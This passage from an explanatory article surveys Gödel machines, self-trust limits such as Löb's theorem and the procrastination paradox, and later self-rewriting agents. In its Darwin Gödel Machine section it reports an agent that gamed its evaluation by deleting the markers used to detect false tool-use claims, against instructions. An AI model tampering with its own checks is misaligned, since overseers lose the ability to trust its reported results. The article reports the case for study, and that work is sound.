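Another way is to limit what the new searcher can do, whatever it proves. Suppose 900 steps remain, the present solver earns 1 unit per step, and the machine can prove that its present searcher is too slow to start any program in that time. Without a rewrite, the machine would earn 900 units. The rewrite installs a solver that earns 1.2 units per step, together with a new searcher. Programs that this searcher approves may control the machine for at most 100 steps in total, after which a fixed guard returns control to the solver. If rewards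 are never negative and these programs cannot damage the guard, the solver or the environment, the machine earns at least $800 \times 1.2 = 960$ units. It can prove this without knowing whether the statements the new searcher proves are true.

The guard must stay out of the new searcher's reach, so the machine gives up part of its ability to rewrite itself. A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, favours this kind of compromise. It suggests assuming a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm while the system built on it becomes very capable, which might make desirable properties easier to prove. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, so that chosen properties of the system remain provable. If people trust the proof checker and leave it alone, the program doesn't have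 to prove the checker sound. But Schmidhuber wanted a machine with no such permanent part.

### Trust as an axiom

If A cannot prove that its theorems are true, the programmer cannot solve the problem by adding this as an axiom. The axiom would have to cover the enlarged system, including the axiom itself. Gödel's coding makes it possible to write such an axiom, but the enlarged system would then prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

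Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how an agent that trusts itself in this way can go wrong. The agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

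Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory presses the button at once, because it cannot infer "the button gets pressed" from "my later self has a proof". The same limit that blocks harmless rewrites prevents endless delay here. They warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A Gödel machine with a known last step could not postpone the task forever, because at that step it would have to press the button or fail. But the axiom would still make A inconsistent, so the machine could prove any target theorem.

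### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem applies when a system is used to prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of this kind, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed. The first system, $T_0$, is standard set theory. Each further system $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the axiom "if $T_n$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every statement $\varphi$. A machine that uses $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$, which can trust one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the machine uses $T_0$ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

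With each rewrite, the machine also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Suppose a ticket costs 100 units and pays 1,000 if $T_5$ is consistent. A machine that uses $T_6$ can prove that the ticket pays, but after one more rewrite it uses $T_5$ and can no longer prove this, so it does not buy the ticket.

The programmer could start the machine at a higher level, but at one rewrite per second, a machine that started with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ would reach $T_0$ in less than twelve days. The machine could also start with all the $T_n$ combined and choose a level at its first rewrite, when it has more information about how many rewrites it will need. But this chain also has to end, because the chosen level is finite and falls with each rewrite.

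This limit is less severe for a Gödel machine than for an agent with no fixed end. A machine with 900 steps left can make at most 900 rewrites, so if it started with $T_{900}$, it would never get below $T_0$. But it would still have to prove that each new searcher is worthwhile despite its weaker axioms, and find an upper limit on the reward from continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that a Gödel machine could rewrite itself only into versions with weaker theories, but call this undesirable.

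### A chain that never ends

In 2013 Fallenstein found a better sequence, made of infinitely many sound systems, each of which can trust the next for a restricted class of statements. The indices now go up, so there is no last system. The statements have the form "for every number $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a program can check $\psi$ for any particular $\ell$. If the environment is computable, "for every $\ell$, the machine causes no disaster up to step $\ell$" has this form.

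One way to construct such a sequence is to let each $T_n$ contain Peano arithmetic and an axiom stating that, unless $n$ codes a proof of 0 = 1 in standard set theory, every statement of the restricted form that $T_{n+1}$ proves is true. If set theory is consistent, no number codes such a proof, and $T_n$ can prove this for its own $n$ by calculation. It can then prove that every statement of the restricted form that $T_{n+1}$ proves is true.

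To see why no $T_n$ proves a false statement of this form, suppose first that set theory is inconsistent. Then infinitely many numbers code a proof of 0 = 1, so the chain reaches one after finitely many steps, wherever it starts. The system with that number is sound because its extra axiom has no effect, so the one before it is sound, and so on back to the start. This argument can be formalized in set theory. Now suppose some $T_n$ does prove a false statement of this form. A finite calculation would show the error, so set theory could prove that $T_n$ is unsound. Since set theory also proves that $T_n$ would be sound if set theory were inconsistent, it would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if set theory is consistent, no $T_n$ proves a false statement of this form.

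The restriction also prevents the procrastination paradox. The statement "the button eventually gets pressed" does not have the required form, because it means that the button is pressed at some step, with no limit on how late that step is.

Only some comparisons of utility can be written in the required form, as a claim about all cases, each of which a program can check. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that lives forever and discounts later rewards so that their total is finite. They restate "the new action is at least as good as the fallback" as the claim that, for every pair of steps $t$ and $t'$, the action's reward up to $t$ plus the most it could earn afterwards is at least the fallback's reward up to $t'$. A program can check each case if the rewards are computable. This works for the relaxed target theorem, which uses $\geq$. The strict version requires that there be a step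 by which the action is certain to stay ahead, so it does not have this form when the agent lives forever. If the agent's life has a known finite length and the rewards are computable, a program can check either version directly.

The axioms still get weaker at each rewrite, because each system proves the consistency of the next, and the next cannot prove its own consistency. However, their strength never reaches a minimum.

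### Leaving the number of steps open

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed another remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, which lets an agent and its successors use the same axioms. The axioms include a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number that they do not specify. One way to write the rule for trust is

$$\kappa > 0 \,\wedge\, \Box\varphi(\kappa) \;\rightarrow\; \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

If a successor proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa - 1$. When $\kappa$ is 0, this rule never applies, so the axioms are true. If the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is 5, everything they prove holds for 5, so the rule is correct when $\kappa$ is 6. By induction, the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is any whole number.

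Suppose the agent must prove that nothing goes wrong for the next $\kappa$ steps. It shows that the present step is safe and that its successor will also prove safety for $\kappa$ steps. The rule lets the agent infer from the successor's proof that the $\kappa - 1$ steps after the present one are safe, which makes $\kappa$ safe steps in all. The successor can repeat the argument with the same axioms. A participant in the forum discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never learns anything about $\kappa$, so it can always approve another like itself.

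An agent that must prove the button gets pressed within $\kappa$ steps will not procrastinate. It cannot rule out that $\kappa$ is 0, so it has to press the button now.

The drawback is that the agent cannot tell how far its guarantee extends. A Gödel machine with 900 steps left has to compare totals over 900 steps, but it cannot prove that $\kappa$ is at least 900. Adding this bound as an axiom brings back the countdown, because the rule would then guarantee the successor a bound of only 899.

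### Probability instead of proof

People trust their future judgment without proving it sound, so a natural idea is to have the machine require high probability instead of proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do, so replacing proof with probability is not enough by itself.

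In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a theory of uncertainty about calculations nobody has completed. Their algorithm sets daily prices for mathematical statements, as if each were a ticket worth 1 if true and 0 if false. It chooses the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A price of 0.8 means the algorithm assigns the statement a probability of 80 percent.

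The algorithm can gain confidence in its own axioms without proving them consistent. For any computable limit on proof length that grows with the number of days $n$, such as $10^n$ symbols, the probability it gives to "these axioms have no proof of a contradiction within today's limit" approaches 1. It also learns to trust its later judgments. Conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 80 percent, it now gives that statement a probability of about 80 percent or more.

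But these results hold in the long run, and the theorems do not specify how many days that takes. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions. A Gödel machine that used it would need a different target theorem, because a 99.9 percent probability that a new searcher is sound does not prove that installing the searcher raises expected utility.

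Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that choose actions by expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. They say an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers to modify its future choices.

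The result is almost immediate if the agent chooses its whole policy at once and utility depends only on how the agent behaves, including after any self-modification. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything. But this agent plans everything in advance, so it never has to trust a choice it cannot predict.

An agent that makes one choice at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows which attempt it is on. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5, and a mixed result pays nothing. If the agent gives probability $q$ to its other choice being red, then red is worth $5q$ and green $10(1-q)$, so it chooses red when $q$ is above two thirds. It would then prefer to modify itself to choose green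 both times. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, and admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, then explores a narrower assumption called faith in joint argmax. The agent expects to do at least as well by letting its later self choose the best action as by fixing that action now. The notes allow this expectation to be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Under their other assumptions, a self-modification can then look better by at most $\varepsilon$. According to the notes, this does not guarantee tiling, because learning would have to reduce the error to zero for all the modifications at once.

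Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. Their agents can also instantly calculate which action has the highest expected utility, whereas a faster proof searcher is useful to a Gödel machine because searching takes time.

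## Attempts to build a Gödel machine and later systems that use the name

By 2011, Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA had begun to turn the design into a program. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a first implementation written in self-referential code. They also showed that different approaches to proof search produce a family of possible Gödel machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes their 2012 work as an early "endeavor to implement Gödel machines". They found a way for a running program to inspect and change itself, but they do not seem to have published a version with a working proof searcher.

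### Sleight, a system that can inspect itself while running

By 2013 the system was called Sleight. It consists of a compiler for the programming language Scheme and a virtual machine that runs the compiled code. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that a program running on Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including the program's variables and its call stack, which lists the functions in progress and the point where each will resume. Sleight keeps all code in variables, so a program can also read and rewrite its own code as it runs.

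Several processes can share the virtual machine, and each can inspect and modify the others. This suits a Gödel machine, which needs a solver, a proof searcher and a scheduler. A process can easily break itself, but Steunebrink said that it cannot crash the virtual machine, so a programmer can safely test rewrites that might go wrong.

A self-inspecting machine also needs control over *when* it inspects itself. Steunebrink imagined a machine that can change anything in its registers, but only at 2:00 a.m. If something goes wrong at noon, it has to wait fourteen hours to fix it. Sleight instead divides its operation into extremely small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave it about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself.

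Inspecting a process halts it by default, but a program can also resume the process immediately and keep a pointer to its state. A program that does this to itself can then observe its own state changing as a result of the observation.

Earlier languages such as 3-Lisp offered similar access through a tower of interpreters, which are programs that read and carry out other programs. A program in the tower can change the rules it runs under by moving up to the interpreter that runs it. Another interpreter runs that one, and so on, in theory without end. Steunebrink objected that the whole machine's behaviour would then have no foundation, because every level would depend on the one above it.

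Sleight needs only one interpreter, together with a stack of saved interpreter states. The idea comes from the experimental languages Brown and Blond of the 1980s. Suppose the proof searcher wants to replace one of the solver's functions:

| Step | What the interpreter runs | What the stack holds |
|---|---|---|
| The solver is at work | Solver | Searcher's state |
| An interruption turns the solver's state into data and takes the searcher's state off the stack | Searcher | Nothing |
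| The searcher replaces the function in the solver's state | Searcher | Nothing |
| The searcher puts its own state on the stack and restarts the solver | Changed solver | Searcher's state |

Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". It helps with proofs as well as programming, because the single interpreter takes the place of the fixed hardware in Schmidhuber's design and its rules can serve as the hardware axioms in A. A proof about any process then rests on the same finite set of rules.

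### What was missing

In 2013 Steunebrink thought the technical problem of self-inspection at any time was solved, but he was still encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, inside a program that Sleight would run. Without these rules, a proof searcher has no axioms about the machine it runs on. He described the rules as extremely simple, but thought there might be theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem.

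He also wanted to find out how well existing theorem provers could prove theorems about running code that contains the prover and has limited time and memory. Sleight executes about 50 million blocks during a one-second proof search. The proof therefore has to predict the machine's state after the search, which depends on how the search goes.

Even with a suitable prover, a complete machine would still have needed axioms about an environment and a way to find a target theorem in reasonable time. Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, spending a lot of time with them, testing them occasionally and correcting them when necessary. As a hedge, he was also working on AERA, an architecture meant to grow from a small initial program.

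His later research included another system that reasons about itself. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outline Holon, which uses category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to derive the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They argue that such a system must be able to tell whether it can preserve a desired property. A Gödel machine must make a similar check at every rewrite, but Holon is a different design.

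In *Can Machines Design?* (2018), Hein and Condat proposed but did not build a "design Gödel machine", an adaptation for engineering and other creative work. Its solver looks for new designs that obey a set of rules, and its proof searcher can change those rules, the solver's methods or itself. Suppose one rule requires every module of a spacecraft to have its own battery. The solver could only compare designs with separate batteries, but the proof searcher could drop the rule after proving that doing so would lead to better spacecraft.

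Hein and Condat's default score for a proposed change is 1 if the target theorem holds for it and 0 otherwise, so it cannot distinguish a slight improvement from a large one. Their sketch includes axioms for a language of components and connections, but they left a more formal version and a proof-of-concept implementation to future work.

As of October 2026, no complete Gödel machine appears to exist. Wu and colleagues say the practical difficulty is obtaining an adequate model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems.

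### Rewriting without proof: Gödel Agent

Since 2024, several groups have kept the idea of a self-rewriting program and part of the Gödel machine's name, but replaced the proof with tests or a language model's judgment. Ren and colleagues explain that earlier self-improving systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights. A language model makes this search much smaller because it can propose edits that a human programmer might make.

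Ren and colleagues divide a modern agent into a model and a *scaffold*, made up of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The systems below that work on coding or mathematical tasks rewrite the scaffold but not the model's weights.

Xunjian Yin and colleagues published Gödel Agent in 2024. A language model reads the agent's running Python code in memory and can replace any function, including those that carry out the rewriting. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a company's position paper, describes systems of this kind as replacing intractable proofs with empirical evaluation. In Gödel Agent, however, the scores on practice tasks serve only as feedback. A rewrite does not have to satisfy any fixed rule, so the model may keep one that lowered the score.

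Using GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, the agent scored 64.2 percent on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. An earlier method, in which a fixed program searches for good agent designs, scored 53.4 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agent scored 34.9 percent and the earlier method 34.6 percent.

Yin and colleagues also ran the process 100 times on MGSM to see how often it failed. In 4 runs the agent broke its own code and stopped, and in 14 its final score was lower than its initial one. The model often corrected its mistakes, but nothing guaranteed that it would.

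### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It begins with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed outer program chooses an agent from an archive. A language model analyzes a task that the agent failed and suggests a change. The agent then edits its own code to make that change. The new version joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

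Test scores matter when the outer program chooses the next parent. Better agents are more likely to have children, but so are agents that have had few. Li and colleagues use a rule of this kind in their self-modifying Lean agents, giving an agent with score $q$ and $n$ children the weight

$$w = \frac{q}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that scores 20 percent and has no children gets 0.2, so it is twice as likely to become the next parent. This lets the search pass through versions that are worse at first, which a Gödel machine could do only after proving that doing so would bring a net benefit.

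The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent's tools, prompts and working methods, but its language models are frozen, as Lu points out. The agent also cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. This is a large restriction by Schmidhuber's standard, since he wanted the machine to be able to rewrite the part that judges rewrites.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on part of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The changes the system discovered included better tools for viewing and editing files, and generating several solutions and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in later agents could not improve the editing, and the score reached 39 percent. In the other, the system kept only the latest version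 instead of an archive, and the score reached 23 percent.

These results support both self-editing and the archive, but they do not guarantee that the next rewrite will help. Users who notice that later versions are worse can return to an archived one, but the test scores may not show the decline.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims, although it had been instructed not to change them. The agent's change disabled the measurement itself, whereas the bounded scores of Moser and colleagues drift away from the true objective without any deception.

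Chance can also raise a best score. Suppose 100 agents each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Their average score will be close to 50 percent, but the best of them will typically score about 66 percent. A system that keeps generating agents and reports the highest score can therefore appear to improve even if its rewrites have no effect. Testing the highest-scoring agent on new tasks would expose this.

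### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent that programs well may still be poor at producing better agents. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to evaluate an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. They named it after Julian Huxley, the biologist whose concept of the clade inspired it.

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 6 each, while agent Y solves 9 and its children solve 12 and 15. X has the higher score, but its clade has 24 successes in 60 attempts, compared with 36 for Y's clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to extend Y's clade. It can rewrite the same kind of agent code as the Darwin system, but its models, tests and selection rule stay fixed.

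Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues call the system an approximation of the Gödel machine. Their argument concerns a quantity they call clade metaproductivity, the expected score of the best agent that a clade will contain when the budget runs out. They prove that exact knowledge of this quantity would be enough to make the decisions a Gödel machine would make, under the following assumptions:

- The utility depends only on the final agent, so rewards earned along the way do not count.
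- Trials are repeatable, unlike events in a Gödel machine's single life.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget, and each self-modification uses one unit.

Under these assumptions, the target theorem compares the expected final score from continuing with the new agent to the expected final score from continuing with the old one. Exact knowledge of clade metaproductivity gives both scores, so no proof is needed.

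But these numbers depend on future rewrites, so the actual system estimates them from the test results of existing descendants. The theorem does not limit the error of this estimate. If the first few descendants in a promising branch score badly by chance, the system could neglect that branch. The assumptions also remove the computation needed for proof search, which is the main reason nobody has built the original machine.

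According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 40 to 56.7 percent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. The Darwin method, using the same models, reached 53.3 percent and took more than twice as much computing time. The two methods solved 34 and 32 tasks respectively, a difference too small to show that one produces better agents, so the saving in computing time is the stronger result.

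These scores are already out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also lists a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues, who reached 78.3 percent, or 47 of the 60 tasks, with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They reached 93.3 percent on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages. Since the systems use different models, a higher final score does not mean that one is better at improving itself. Comparing each agent with its own starting point is more informative. By that measure, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which does not use the name "Gödel", did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 17 to 53 percent on a random selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

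### Lean proofs of answers, not of rewrites

The self-modifying agents that Li and colleagues published in July 2026 use formal proof again, but only for their answers to mathematical problems, not for the changes they make to themselves.

A rewritten agent must first pass basic tests that confirm its code runs and returns output in the expected form. It then tries to prove a set of theorems. A fixed part of the system checks each proof again in Lean, whatever the agent reports. This check rejects proofs that use `sorry`, which lets a user skip a step, or that add a command that might replace the theorem with another one. The agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the procedure for making further rewrites, but the scoring, the rules for choosing tasks and the language model stay the same.

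This makes the scores hard to fake, but it does not prove the effect of each rewrite. One agent allowed itself up to twelve attempts to repair a failed proof, but it solved only 26.3 percent of its practice tasks, compared with 37 percent for the original agent on the initial set. Its repairs made the prompts longer, which caused model calls to time out or stop early. An agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9 percent of the separate test problems, slightly fewer than the original agent.

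The best agents wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. Many of the tools they developed checked whether a lemma existed, because language models often invent plausible names for lemmas. One agent developed a more ambitious procedure that planned up to five lemmas, proved them separately and tried to combine them into a proof of the main theorem. The lemmas often did not fit together, and proving them earned no credit if the main proof failed.

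Li and colleagues also made the practice tasks harder as the agents improved. The best agent then reached the 45.1 percent reported earlier, compared with 32.0 percent when the tasks stayed the same. However, they ran each version only once, and they gave the separate test to nine agents from the run with changing tasks and two from the run with fixed tasks, so the run with changing tasks had more chances to produce a high score.

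Mathematics has the advantage of a fixed standard for correct proofs. Li and colleagues contrast their system with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents and is meant for tasks without a fixed correct answer. A rising score is harder to interpret in that system because the change may be in the evaluator rather than the agent.

### Limiting the chance of a bad rewrite

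The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues does certify rewrites, though with statistics instead of a formal proof. As described earlier, it divides a fixed allowance for error among all its tests. Let $\alpha_k$ be the allowance for test $k$ and $\delta$ the total. Then

$$P(\text{ever accepting a non-improvement}) \leq \sum_k \alpha_k \leq \delta$$

A non-improvement is any change that lowers the chosen score or leaves it the same. The first inequality holds because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the errors' separate probabilities. Some of the experiments use $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first three tests have allowances of 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent, and the total never exceeds 5 percent.

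The result depends on several conditions. The system must choose the candidate before it collects the evidence for the test, and the test must be valid given everything that happened before. The system must also install exactly the version it tested. Every failed test uses up its share of the allowance, so the system cannot reset the allowance after a run of failures.

A candidate can change a model, its training procedure or the code for a task, but not the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the remaining allowance. The guarantee covers the score on specified data, whereas a Gödel machine's target theorem covers all its future reward, including the effect of a rewrite on later rewrites.

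In one experiment, the system adjusted a program that calculates areas under curves. Wu and colleagues ran four acceptance rules 2,000 times each, with 40 proposed changes per run:

| Rule | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Final success rate | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| A separate 5 percent test for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
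| A shared 5 percent allowance | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The shared allowance avoided the errors of quick screening but needed almost nine times as many comparisons. The separate tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the shared allowance, although they offer no guarantee for the whole run. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers from the program, even quick screening made no errors, so the extra comparisons brought no benefit.

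They also tried the method on artificial data with weaker effects. Errors occurred in 3.35 to 3.95 percent of runs with separate tests and in 0.15 to 0.20 percent with the shared allowance. But nearly all the errors that the shared allowance avoided involved changes that had no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes, so the final results were worse in all four settings.

Another experiment trained an image classifier. The first proposed change lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the network. In 25,000 random comparisons, only the new version was right in 3,941 and only the old version in 954, so the system accepted the change. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.36 to 77.35 percent. A version trained for as long at the old rate reached 68.76 percent, so about 3.4 points of the gain came from extra training.

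For the second change, the counts were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it. On the separate images, the rejected version scored 77.39 percent, almost the same as the version it would have replaced. This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also stop counting their older results on CIFAR-10 (another image test) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified improvements, because the reported bounds do not justify acceptance. On CIFAR-100, a matched comparison gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points, whereas an earlier figure of 5.5 points used a different baseline.

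Small improvements need a great deal of evidence. For a simple test, Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of comparisons that is large enough to detect a gain $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

With the allowances above, detecting a gain of one percentage point with 80 percent probability takes about 200,000 comparisons at the first test and 330,000 at the tenth. Detecting a gain of ten points takes about 2,000 at the first and 3,300 at the tenth. More efficient tests may need fewer. Comparing two image classifiers on one picture takes little time, but comparing two coding agents on one task can mean running both for many minutes.

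If the evidence from each test is limited, the improvements eventually stop. Suppose no test can produce evidence more than 1,000 times as probable for a good change as for a useless one. A useless change passes test $k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$, so a good one passes with probability at most $1{,}000\,\alpha_k$. With a total allowance of 5 percent across all tests, the expected number of accepted changes is at most 50, however long the system runs. To exceed that limit, the system has to collect stronger evidence per test.

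### Improvements that make learning impossible

A learning system can go wrong even when it correctly proves that a change will raise its score. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. This requirement is much narrower than Schmidhuber's because it leaves out utility over the rest of the machine's life.

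Suppose the agent learns to sort numbers into two classes with a polynomial, and its utility is its accuracy on the examples it has seen. A higher degree allows a more complicated boundary between the classes. With 100 different numbers, a polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labels, even random ones. The agent may therefore keep proving that a higher degree improves its accuracy until it has memorised the examples without learning how to classify new numbers.

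Wang and colleagues study whether an agent that changes itself can still learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever distribution they come from. They prove that it can if and only if the combined capacity of all the models it might reach is limited. Capacity here measures how many different patterns of labels a family of models can reproduce. Limiting each model separately is not enough, because a large collection of simple models may contain one that fits any given set of examples.

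They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a capacity limit that depends on the number of training examples. The capacity limit can exclude a change that looks useful on the available data. Their guarantees assume that all examples come independently from the same unchanging source, which may not be true of a coding agent's tasks.
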